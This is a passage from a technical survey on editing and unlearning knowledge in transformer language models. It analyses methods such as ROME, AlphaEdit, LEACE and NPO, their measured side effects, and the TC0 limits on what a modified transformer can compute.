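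ROME collapses faster than typical overlaps would predict. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama-3-8B one fact at a time, using ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. The score for giving the new answers fell from 0.99 after one edit to 0.61 after ten and 0.08 after a hundred. With overlaps of 0.008, a hundred equal edits would move another value by only 0.08 times the size of one edit if the signs were random, and by 0.8 times in the worst case. Either the keys of facts overlap more than keys in general, or the value changes $\delta_i$ are very large compared with ordinary values.

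*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the changes are larger than necessary. An unedited Llama3-8B assigns an average probability of 49% to the facts it has learned. After editing with a version of ROME that handles many facts at once, it assigned 99% to the edited facts. Stopping the search for the new value as soon as the new answer became the most likely one reduced this to 61%. Interference is proportional to $\delta_i$, so a smaller change to the edited fact should disturb other facts less.

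They also found that the edited matrices grew with every update. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, the norm (overall size) of edited matrices in Llama3-8B had grown to more than ten times its original value. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the edited layers then produced 85% of the total length of all layers' contributions to the residual stream. Layer 8 alone produced almost 40%, compared with 1% before. Such large outputs drown out the rest of the stream, as an overly strong steering vector does. The text was unrelated to the edits, so the edits' contributions evidently did not cancel well enough to prevent large-scale interference.

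### What later methods achieved

Gupta and colleagues designed ENCORE to limit both problems. It stops the search for each new value early, and it chooses the new matrix by minimising

$$\lambda_p\sum_i\|\hat W k_0^i - W_0 k_0^i\|^2 + \sum_j\|\hat W k_e^j - v_e^j\|^2 + \lambda_n\|\hat W - W_0\|^2.$$

The first term protects a sample of existing keys $k_0^i$, the second inserts the new facts, and the third keeps the matrix close to the original $W_0$. Unlike ROME, this method does not require each new value to be exact, so it can give up a little accuracy on an edit to reduce damage elsewhere.

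Three other methods have gone further. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes each update in one step from the model's internal state and the gradient of its error, after normalising both with running averages over all edits so far. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LocFT-BF, which uses ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to one matrix or layer, on all the edits together. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) refines UltraEdit into StableEdit, which uses more thorough whitening and starts with a small set of warm-up edits. The table gives one large test of each method.

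| Method and model | Facts edited | Order of editing | Success on the edited facts | Test of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE, Llama3-8B | 10,000 from CounterFact | 100 at a time | New answer more likely than the old one for 89% | Six tasks, no noticeable loss after 10,000 edits |
| UltraEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2 million from UltraEditBench | 100 at a time | 83% by exact match | Four tasks, almost no change, but only up to 20,000 edits |
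| LocFT-BF, Qwen2.5-72B | 100,000 from ZsRE | All together, in several passes | 99.8% in freely written answers | Five tasks, average fell from 64.8% to 62.5% |
| StableEdit, Llama-3-8B | 500,000 from WikiBigEdit | 100 at a time | 72% on the benchmark's measure | Five tasks, nearly stable, but only up to 30,000 edits |

The success rates are not comparable. Under ENCORE's measure, an edit succeeds whenever the new answer is more likely than the old one, which would happen half the time by chance. MEMIT scored 50% on the same test, so its edits in Llama3-8B had in effect disappeared.

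UltraEdit's scores also depend heavily on the measure of success. On 20,000 ZsRE facts, Gu and colleagues report exact-match success rates of 90% for Llama-3-8B and 85% for Mistral-7B. When another language model judged the answers, the rates were 53% and 24%. Yang, Tang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B write its answers freely, and UltraEdit succeeded on only 35% of 3,000 ZsRE facts. They note that the conventional test overestimates success because it gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each next token.

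The lack of a test of general ability after two million edits matters more. Gu and colleagues say that cost prevented them from testing edited models at that scale. Yang, Tang and colleagues compared LocFT-BF with UltraEdit and RLEdit, an editor that trains a second network to propose the weight changes, on up to 100,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Beyond 20,000 edits, the models edited with UltraEdit and RLEdit declined sharply in general ability, while those edited with LocFT-BF kept theirs. This does not contradict the results of Gu and colleagues, whose tests of general ability stopped at 20,000 edits. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but until someone repeats it, the two-million figure shows only that the edits were applied and mostly recalled, not that the model kept its general abilities.

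### Editing facts together or one after another

LocFT-BF solves an easier problem than the other methods because it can return to earlier facts while learning later ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues show how much this helps by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 1,000 facts in two ways. When they trained on one fact at a time, moving on once the model had learned it, the final model still gave the new answer for 96% of the last 200 facts but only 51% of the first 200. The groups in between scored 71, 76 and 86%. The interference formula predicts this pattern for successive edits, although it covers only ROME's kind of update. When they trained on all 1,000 facts together, every group scored between 97 and 99%.

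The result weakens the claim that superposition is the fundamental obstacle. A matrix with 14,336 columns can map at most 14,336 keys exactly to arbitrary values. But LocFT-BF put seven times as many facts into one such matrix in Llama-3-8B, with nearly perfect success. This is possible because the matrix doesn't have to produce one particular vector for each fact, just any vector that leads to the right answer. So the matrix could store the new facts despite the overlaps, and much of the forgetting in the other procedure came from adding facts without revisiting the earlier ones.

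For a stream of new facts, Yang, Tang and colleagues propose keeping all past edits and training on the whole collection whenever a new fact or small batch arrives, so each update uses more training data than the last. LocFT-BF also memorised facts better than it generalised them. In the 72-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell from 99.8% on the original questions to 57.6% on rephrased ones.

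Ma and colleagues report that early edits can help later ones. They used UltraEdit and RLEdit to edit 20,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and measured success only on the second half. Success on these facts was higher when the first half had already been edited than when editing started at the midpoint. If every edit added to the damage, success should have been lower.

Their explanation is that both methods normalise the gradients with running averages, which are unreliable until many edits have contributed to them. With accurate averages, the method can subtract the direction that all gradients share, which would otherwise push every update the same way. The remainder differs from one fact to the next. Ma and colleagues prove that the updates then stay bounded in size, and that updates for unrelated facts become orthogonal on average. Under these conditions, interference mostly cancels instead of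 adding up.

The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing continues. The researchers cannot observe this directly, but their running estimates stabilized. Successive updates in GPT-J were also nearly orthogonal, as the theorem predicts. The content of the early edits seems to matter little, since replacing StableEdit's warm-up facts with medical ones changed the scores by 0.43 points on average.

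One of their experiments does not show that normalisation prevents damage, as they suggest it does. Without normalisation, StableEdit has a success rate of 39.13% on Mistral-7B, which they report as a collapse. But the unedited model scores 39.14%, and its other scores are equally close, so the edits had become too weak to have any effect. In a more informative experiment, Gu and colleagues kept UltraEdit's normalisation but stopped updating the averages. Success fell to 1%, far below that of the unedited models. Outdated averages can therefore ruin a model, which supports the statistical explanation.

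### Lossless and usable

The interference formula rules out lossless editing by any rank-one update of ROME's form, because a lossless edit must leave the matrix's output for every other key exactly the same. Even the first edit changes some of these outputs, since the overlaps are not zero. This does not determine whether the model stays usable, because small changes to thousands of values may never alter the text.

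None of the large experiments achieved lossless editing. ENCORE left only 60% of the facts closely related to an edited fact unaffected, although scores on general tasks held up. In UltraEdit's test on unrelated facts, Llama-3-8B answered 27% of the questions correctly before editing and 69% after 20,000 edits. The score would have stayed the same if the edits had left unrelated knowledge alone. These questions come from the same database and have the same style as the edited ones, so the model probably learned something about them from the edits. Although the score improved, it does not measure what the edits left untouched.

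Any finite limit on the number of edits therefore requires a tolerance and an assumption about how the disturbances add up. This applies to the "editing budget" of about 13 in Guo's *The Deterministic Horizon*. If 13 edits exhaust a tolerance when all disturbances point the same way, it would typically take about 169 edits to exhaust it when the disturbances have random signs. A budget of 13 would contradict every result in the table if it were a limit on how many facts one can edit before a model stops being usable. It could be compatible with all of them if it were a limit on some stricter internal measure of disturbance, because a model can stay usable long after its internal values have moved.

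### AlphaEdit and the guarantee from a null space

Architectural reasoning can also produce promises of safety. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a projection to MEMIT's method to protect existing knowledge. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to protect, and let *P* be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to all of them, called the null space, so that $PK_0 = 0$. If every update has the form $\Delta P$, then

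$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta\,(PK_0) = WK_0.$$

The protected outputs do not change, no matter how large $\Delta$ is or how many updates follow. The algebra behind this is as sound as the theorem about prefixes.

In the comparison by Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, AlphaEdit did much better than ROME at first and then failed completely. These are its scores for Llama-3-8B on ZsRE, with edits made one at a time:

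| Edits | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 7,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The projection should protect the model's answers to unrelated questions, but after 1,000 edits the score on those questions had fallen much further than the score on the edited ones. The equation above cannot be wrong, so the error must be in using it to predict the model's behaviour. That prediction holds only if the protected keys cover everything the model needs and do not change.

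AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. An update to layer 4 alters the residual stream, which changes the keys that reach layers 5 to 8. Suppose the protected key is (1, 0), so that updates may use only the second coordinate. If edits in an earlier layer shift the key to (1, 0.1), the output changes by a tenth of the total update along that coordinate. An update of size 1 causes an error of 0.1, and the error reaches 1 once the accumulated updates total 10.

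Gupta and colleagues found that 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit roughly doubled the norm of the edited matrices in Llama3-8B and raised layer 8's share of the total output length from 1% to 7%. When they added early stopping to the search for each new value, AlphaEdit's overall editing score rose from 62 to 73 out of 100. The projection was the same in both cases, so the size of the updates matters even inside the null space.

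The premise that the protected keys cover everything is also doubtful. AlphaEdit estimates the null space from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. That many keys will normally span all 14,336 dimensions, which leaves no direction perpendicular to all of them. The method then has to treat directions in which the keys have small components as if they were empty, so the equation holds only approximately. Text unlike the sample may also produce keys with larger components in those directions. Either an incomplete sample or moving keys is enough to break the guarantee, and the published comparisons do not separate their effects.

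The point of failure also depends on the procedure and the model, so the projection doesn't imply a fixed number of edits. Gupta and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from CounterFact in batches of 100, which takes 100 updates instead of 10,000, and AlphaEdit was still partly working at the end. Gu and colleagues used the same batch size with 20,000 ZsRE facts and report a success rate of 74% in Llama-3-8B and 0% in Mistral-7B.

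*MEMOIR*, by Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, proposes an alternative of the same name that leaves the original weights unchanged. It writes each edit to 4,096 of the 14,336 columns of an additional matrix and records which columns it used. When a new question would activate a similar set of columns, the model uses the part of the matrix that belongs to the matching edit. Otherwise, it ignores the matrix. After 15,000 edits, the model scored 0.87 on edited questions, 0.78 on rephrased ones and 0.98 on unrelated ones. Protecting unrelated knowledge now depends on recognising which questions are about an edited fact, rather than on the geometry of keys in one crowded matrix. This requires a component that an ordinary transformer does not have.

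### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME also starts from a claim about where facts are located. The claim comes from causal tracing, which disturbs the model's processing of the subject's name and then restores internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Restoring states in the middle layers' MLPs had the largest effect, so ROME edits there. This seems natural if facts are entries in a store, since one would expect to edit an entry where it is.

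Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the strength of a layer's causal tracing result barely predicted how well an edit to that layer would work. Edits could succeed even in layers where, according to the tracing, the model did not store the fact.

Experiments by Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest that edits can succeed at almost any location in a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 facts at 160 locations, covering five choices of module in each of 32 layers, and did the same for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly every location gave almost perfect success on the edited questions, but the side effects depended on location. The models handled rephrased questions best after changes to early layers, and kept their general abilities best after changes to one of the two MLP matrices in late layers. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers chose layer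 22, far from the layers that ROME and its successors edit.

An edit can work at a layer other than the one that stores the fact, because layers share the residual stream. A later layer can outweigh what an earlier one has written, and an earlier layer can change what a later one reads. In the network $y = abx$, doubling either weight doubles the output, whichever weight "contains" the original number. Causal tracing identifies states that matter for the old answer, but editing requires a place where a change will produce the new answer with few side effects. An edit that outweighs the old answer may also leave the original information in the weights, which is harmless when correcting a fact but not when the aim is to remove it.

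## Whether knowledge can be removed selectively

Researchers use the term "unlearning" for three different goals. The weakest is suppression, where the model no longer gives the information in its answers. A stronger goal is erasure from the activations, where the information can't be recovered from the model's internal states either. The third is retrain equivalence, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten (the forget set). In each case the model must keep what it learned from the remaining data (the retain set), because otherwise replacing its weights with random ones would be enough.

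Reaching one goal does not guarantee the others. A model retrained without a news article may still state a fact from it if ten other articles report the same fact, so retrain equivalence does not imply suppression. It does not imply erasure either, because two models can behave alike while their internal states differ.

Each goal has its own impossibility argument. For suppression, Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the model still gives a small probability. Repeated sampling has a similar effect. If a model gives the forbidden answer 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 samples contains it. Neither argument depends on the transformer architecture or the model's internal states.

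### Erasing a concept from the activations

Let *x* be a model's state at some layer, and let *z* be 1 for texts with a certain property, such as being about biology, and 0 for all others. A linear classifier guesses *z* from a score $a^\top x + c$. *LEACE* (2023) establishes exactly when this cannot work. No linear score predicts *z* better than a constant does, under any convex loss, if and only if the two groups have the same mean state:

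$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z = 0].$$

A convex loss is a measure of error whose graph never curves downwards, such as squared error or the logistic loss that people usually use to train classifiers. If the means are equal, every linear score has the same average in both groups. Convexity implies that replacing a varying score with its average never increases the average loss, so no linear score does better than a constant. If the means differ, a score that increases slightly in the direction of the difference has a lower squared error than a constant, so equal means are necessary as well as sufficient.

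The erasure method, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the states as little as possible:

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states, and *P* projects onto the difference between the group means after whitening. For a property with two values, LEACE removes one direction out of thousands. Deleting the direction in which the means differ also makes the means equal, but it usually changes the states more. Suppose a state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the group means differ by (1, 1). Deleting that direction moves a state by an average squared distance of 50.5, while LEACE moves it by about 2. The two methods are the same if the states have a mean of zero and spread equally in all directions, so *MidSteer* (2026) describes steering that deletes a direction as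 a special case of LEACE.

Equal means do not stop a non-linear reader. Take the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let each point's label be the product of its coordinates. The first two points have the label 1 and the other two have −1. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, yet two ReLU neurons recover the label at every point:

$$x_1 x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) - 1.$$

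Any MLP in a transformer can do this, so a property that no linear probe detects may still affect the model's output. Even some linear rules beat chance here, such as answering 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and −1 otherwise, which is right for three of the four points. The theorem permits this because the error rate is not a convex loss. A linear classifier trained to the optimum with the logistic loss, which is convex, would give all four points the same score.

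The two groups would need the same distribution of states to prevent every reader from telling them apart, and equalising only the means can even make the distributions easier to distinguish. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a version of the method that uses each text's true label during erasure, and warns that it can increase the information available to non-linear readers. Suppose the states in one group are 0 or 4 equally often, with a mean of 2, while those in the other are 0 three quarters of the time and 4 otherwise, with a mean of 1. Subtracting each group's mean leaves −2 and 2 in the first group, and −1 and 3 in the second. The means are now equal, but the groups no longer share any values, so a non-linear reader can identify the group from any single state.

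*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser, but not necessarily on new data. LEACE also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the eraser. LEACE therefore provably achieves a limited kind of erasure with little change to the rest of the state, but it does not remove the knowledge from the model.

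### Suppressed answers in readable states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's outputs can reveal almost nothing about an answer that its final state still contains. Suppose that the sensitive answer *S* shifts the final state *r* along a direction *v* by an amount $\mu_S$, on top of normally distributed noise with variance $\tau^2$. Let *W* be the output matrix. If all the entries of *Wv* are equal to within $\varepsilon$, moving along *v* adds nearly the same number to every token's score, and the softmax cancels it. The theorem gives two bounds on the mutual information *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

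$$I(S; r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S; \text{output} \mid \text{context}) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. With a variance of 15, $\tau = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the state contains at least 2 bits of information about the answer, while the next token contains at most 0.002 bits. The first bound depends only on the layers that produce the state, and the second shrinks to zero as the output matrix becomes insensitive to *v*. The answer can therefore be completely suppressed in the next token without being erased from the state.

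The first bound guarantees nothing for most factual answers, because the entropy power is zero for any quantity with finitely many values, such as a year. The conclusion still holds, because a state that shifts with the answer always carries some information about it. But the theorem only proves that some weights hide an answer in this way. Experiments would have to show whether unlearning methods produce such weights.

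Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer of several unlearned models, so they could read text directly from that layer's states. They trained these probes on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the rest. One question was about the year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John. A Llama 2 model unlearned with NPO, a common method, answered 2004, but the probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. On news articles, models unlearned with any of the established methods scored low on verbatim recall at the output, but the probes recovered much more of the text from several layers. The results were similar for fictitious biographies and hazardous biology.

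The probes may overstate what the states contain. The biographies come with 20 questions for each of 20 authors, so a probe can learn something about an author in training and reuse it in the test. The paper doesn't compare the results with those from a model that had never seen the data, which would be the right baseline.

Retraining tests instead check for knowledge left in the weights, by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model on part of the forget set and measuring how much comes back. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this for 75 steps on the news articles. In the table, GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. SimNPO and SAM are variants of NPO, and SAM is designed to resist retraining. PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, trains the model against the probes. Higher scores mean more knowledge remains.

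| Method | Verbatim recall | After retraining | Questions on content | After retraining | Best of 64 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 96.4 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 93.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 92.0 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 |

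NPO had almost eliminated verbatim recall, but 75 steps of retraining restored most of it. The methods had not even suppressed the content well, since every model still scored at least 80 on the best of 64 sampled answers. PARS made retraining less effective on the news articles, but on the biographies it scored the same as NPO after retraining.

Some of the recovery must be new learning, because after retraining, the GradDiff and SimNPO models recalled the articles better than the original model had. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask it about others that do not follow from them. If it also recalls the others, they must still have been in the weights.

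### Matching a model that never saw the data

Retrain equivalence faces a different obstacle, which Yu, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Developers train language models in stages, and the final weights depend on the order of those stages. An unlearning method that uses only gradients from the forget set has no information about that order. If two models were trained on the same data in different orders, the method would have to bring both to the same retrained model.

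Their theorem shows that this fails for linear regression with more parameters than data. The two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders. Both then unlearn *k* examples, with inputs *X* and answers *y*, by gradient ascent, which is training in reverse to increase the error. With step size $\eta$, each step changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X^\top(X\theta_{t-1} - y).$$

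Subtracting one model's update from the other's removes *y*, so the difference $\Delta_t$ between their weights obeys

$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)^{t}\,\Delta_0.$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ has no negative eigenvalues, so no part of the difference shrinks. The part in directions covered by the forget set grows exponentially, and the rest stays the same. At 10% growth per step, a difference of 0.01 in those directions reaches 1.17 after 50 steps. Yu, He and colleagues prove that the initial difference includes such a growing part when the data come from continuous distributions. Once the squared distance between the two models' predictions exceeds four times the permitted error, at most one of them can be within that error of the retrained model.

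The difference grows because the training runs in reverse. Ordinary training on retained data, with a small enough step size, instead multiplies the difference by $I - \frac{2\eta}{k}X_r^\top X_r$, where $X_r$ contains the retained inputs, and so shrinks it in the directions those inputs cover. Yu, He and colleagues therefore exclude methods that use retained data, such as GradDiff, along with methods that prepare for unlearning during training and certified procedures with stronger access to the model or data. The theorem concerns what an algorithm can do with limited information and does not involve attention or layers, so the link to transformers comes from experiments.

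The experiments used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each fine-tuned in four stages: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or fourth, while the other stages kept their order. Without the refusals, all four versions of a model have the same training history and so the same retraining target.

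They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, using only the forget set. After one pass with gradient ascent, the log-probability of refusing in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 14.9 if the model had learned the refusals first, and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. Unlearning was slowest right after the model had learned the refusals in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the largest models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. In two Llama models, versions that started with nearly identical predictions still diverged within a few steps.

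Training order also affected how much the model forgot. In a smaller test, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on two phrasings of a compliant answer and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests, using six orders. They then applied unlearning to one of the two phrasings. In four of the orders, only that phrasing became unlikely and the other remained likely. In the remaining two, both became less likely than the refusal. Unlearning would have appeared to succeed in all six models if the researchers had tested only the targeted phrasing.

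Yu, He and colleagues compared the versions only with one another, so their results do not measure how far any version was from the retrained model. The results show that the same procedure cannot be reliably right for all the versions, but they do not show that a more informed procedure would fail.

### Knowledge that shares its representation

Removing knowledge selectively should be hard if the model represents it in the same directions as knowledge worth keeping. Superposition makes some sharing likely, and an update that changes a shared direction affects everything that uses it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that removing one entity can therefore damage another that has no obvious connection to it. This argument shows that selective removal is impossible only if removal has to change the shared directions and no other change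 to the weights can repair the damage.

In the linear setting of LEACE, one such conflict has a short proof. He, Li and colleagues study chest X-rays, from which a reader should be able to diagnose a collapsed lung (*w*) but not detect a chest tube (*z*), which reveals past treatment. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the states of those with and without a tube have equal means, $m_1$ for patients with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ for the others. The overall means then differ by

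$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid z=0] = \beta\,(m_1 - m_0), \qquad \beta = P(w{=}1 \mid z{=}1) - P(w{=}1 \mid z{=}0).$$

If 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and 20% of those without one do, $\beta$ is 0.6. Hiding the tube from every linear reader across the whole population then requires $m_1 = m_0$, which also hides the diagnosis. The alternative is to hide the tube only among patients with the same diagnosis and accept that the diagnosis still gives some information about the tube. A wider network would not resolve this conflict, because it comes from the association between the tube and the diagnosis.

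*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested the argument in language models by changing the model and keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with the biology articles as the knowledge to forget. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on biology articles updated only these parameters. For a tenth of all other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Each model was trained this way for a different share of its steps (the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%), and in the ordinary way before that.

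The more they used this procedure, the further apart the model's states for biology articles and for other articles were, by three measures. They then applied three unlearning methods, without using information about which parameters were reserved, and compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, which pushes the states for unwanted topics towards random directions, the damage to other knowledge was about four times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the ordinary one. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their original values, the damage was 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

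This is the best evidence that shared representations make unlearning harder, although the training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. For example, it concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, which alone might make removal easier. The six models also fall into two clusters, with most of the change between 40% and 60%, so they are weaker evidence of a gradual relationship than six models would normally be.

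A factor of four also falls far short of showing that selective removal is impossible, and the choice of method mattered more. RMU damaged other knowledge about a hundred times less than the third method did, perhaps partly because it removes less. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RMU on fictitious biographies, the best of 64 sampled answers scored 96.7, compared with 84.3 for the original model.

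Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to predict, before running any unlearning, which knowledge would leak. They built networks of the people, places and things in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles on US senators, linking those that appear together. A prompt gets a high entanglement score if it names many entities close to the central ones. They unlearned each domain in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using two methods. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations, and the other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained data.

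Before unlearning, the models recalled more facts in response to prompts with higher scores, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent, they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so more connected facts were less likely to be recalled. Shah and colleagues suggest that connected facts share parameters, which gradient ascent changes repeatedly. Entanglement among the facts to be forgotten can therefore help remove them, although their entanglement with other facts causes damage to knowledge that should be kept.

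Shah and colleagues' best predictor reached an AUC of 0.834 on new prompts from the same domains, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Besides the entanglement score, it used the unlearning method, model size, domain and prompt style, so the AUC does not reflect entanglement alone. When they trained a simpler version on one domain and tested it on the other, the AUC was only 0.65 to 0.69. The entanglement score describes a prompt's wording rather than the model's representations. Shah and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal because rewriting prompts to change their scores changed recall as predicted. But the rewrites added or removed names and details, which also changes how much the prompt reveals.

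For image generators, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower bound on the damage. If $\kappa$ is the share of a concept's activation region that overlaps with other concepts, and the erased model still draws the concept with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, then the average change $\gamma$ in the activations for other concepts satisfies

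$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L},$$

where *L* limits how strongly a change in activations can affect the image. The proof assumes that erasure must move the activations at the layer under study. A method that acts only on later layers could suppress a concept without doing so, much as an output matrix can ignore a direction in the final state. In tests of thirteen methods, none both suppressed more than 90% of direct requests for the concept and preserved more than 80% of related ones, on average over five concepts. The method that erased most thoroughly kept 32% of its ability to draw the neighbours of "castle", which overlaps little with other concepts, and 2% for "dog", which overlaps a great deal. The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is not a pure transformer. In FLUX, which is, one method also damaged related concepts selectively, but the researchers could not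 measure the overlap.

### Separating knowledge during training

The architecture alone cannot rule out unlearning, because retraining the same architecture from scratch on the retained data produces a model without the knowledge. An unlearning method may change any weight, so it could always reach that model. The obstacles are the compute and data needed to find it. The arguments about training order and shared representations therefore apply to removal with limited compute and data after ordinary training. The training-order argument strictly rules out methods that see only the forget set, at least in linear models, while the argument from shared representations has so far shown only that removal is harder.

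Developers can avoid much of this drawback by filtering the unwanted data out before training. The resulting model meets the standard of retrain equivalence by definition. Wybitul and colleagues used a model trained without the biology articles as their reference, and stopped unlearning soon after the loss on biology exceeded the reference model's.

Another way to remove knowledge is the training procedure in their experiment, Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in 2025 for removing abilities. After training, a developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes the knowledge concentrated there. The labels do not have to be perfect. Articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that nobody has labeled, and Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the reserved parameters absorb some of it. A filter that relies on the same labels would leave that material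 in the training data.

Both approaches require developers to know before training what they will want to remove. Developers can realistically know this for a topic such as biological weapons, but not for private data that someone asks them to delete years later. Neither approach prevents anyone from teaching the model the unwanted material afterwards.

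## What a modified transformer still cannot compute

Fine-tuning, editing and steering can only teach a model what a transformer of the same shape can compute with some choice of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0, a class defined by very shallow circuits, if it must answer in one forward pass (a single run through its layers). Steering vectors, weight edits, LoRA updates and fixed-length prompts don't change the number of layers, the width or the precision, so the modified model has the same limit.

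### Shallow circuits and five cups

A circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of input bits into an output bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the time it needs if all gates work in parallel. Kolaitis and Sengupta define TC0 as the problems that can be solved with one circuit for each input length, where all the circuits have the same depth and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates compute NOT, AND, OR or majority, and all except NOT may have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0.

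To prove that transformers compute only functions in TC0, one builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connects them. The hardest operation is the weighted average that attention takes over all *n* positions. If the precision grows only with the logarithm of *n* (roughly 20 bits for a million tokens), majority gates can compute this average at a fixed depth. An *L*-layer transformer then becomes a circuit whose depth is *L* times a constant, and a longer input increases the circuit's size without increasing its depth.

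Some problems seem to need more depth as the input grows. Suppose five cups stand in a row, each token of the input rearranges them, and the question is where the first cup ends up. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains every problem in TC0. If it also contains problems outside TC0, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long inputs in one pass. With four cups the problem is in TC0, because the rearrangements of four objects have a simpler algebraic structure.

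### Why interventions stay in the class

A steering vector adds fixed numbers to the residual stream, which a circuit can do with a small, constant increase in depth. A weight edit or a LoRA update replaces a matrix with another of the same size. A prompt of *k* fixed tokens can be handled by taking the circuit for inputs of length *n* + *k* and setting the prompt's inputs to constants. The theorem holds for all weights, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about training, unlike the predictions about deleted components and special axes in the residual stream.

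The TC0 limit applies to much more than steering, editing and unlearning. TC0 allows any fixed number of layers and a width that grows polynomially with the input, so retraining every weight and adding a thousand layers would still leave the model in TC0. The limit therefore gives no reason to expect steering to be weaker than full retraining. It also restricts only the abilities an intervention can add, whereas most steering and all unlearning aim to select or remove abilities.

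This limit also holds only if the intervention is simple. If a separate program tracks the cups and then adds a vector that favours the right answer, the combined system solves the task, because the program has done the computation that needed depth. Small adapters that compute a new vector from each state cannot do this as long as their depth is fixed.

### The length at which the limit applies

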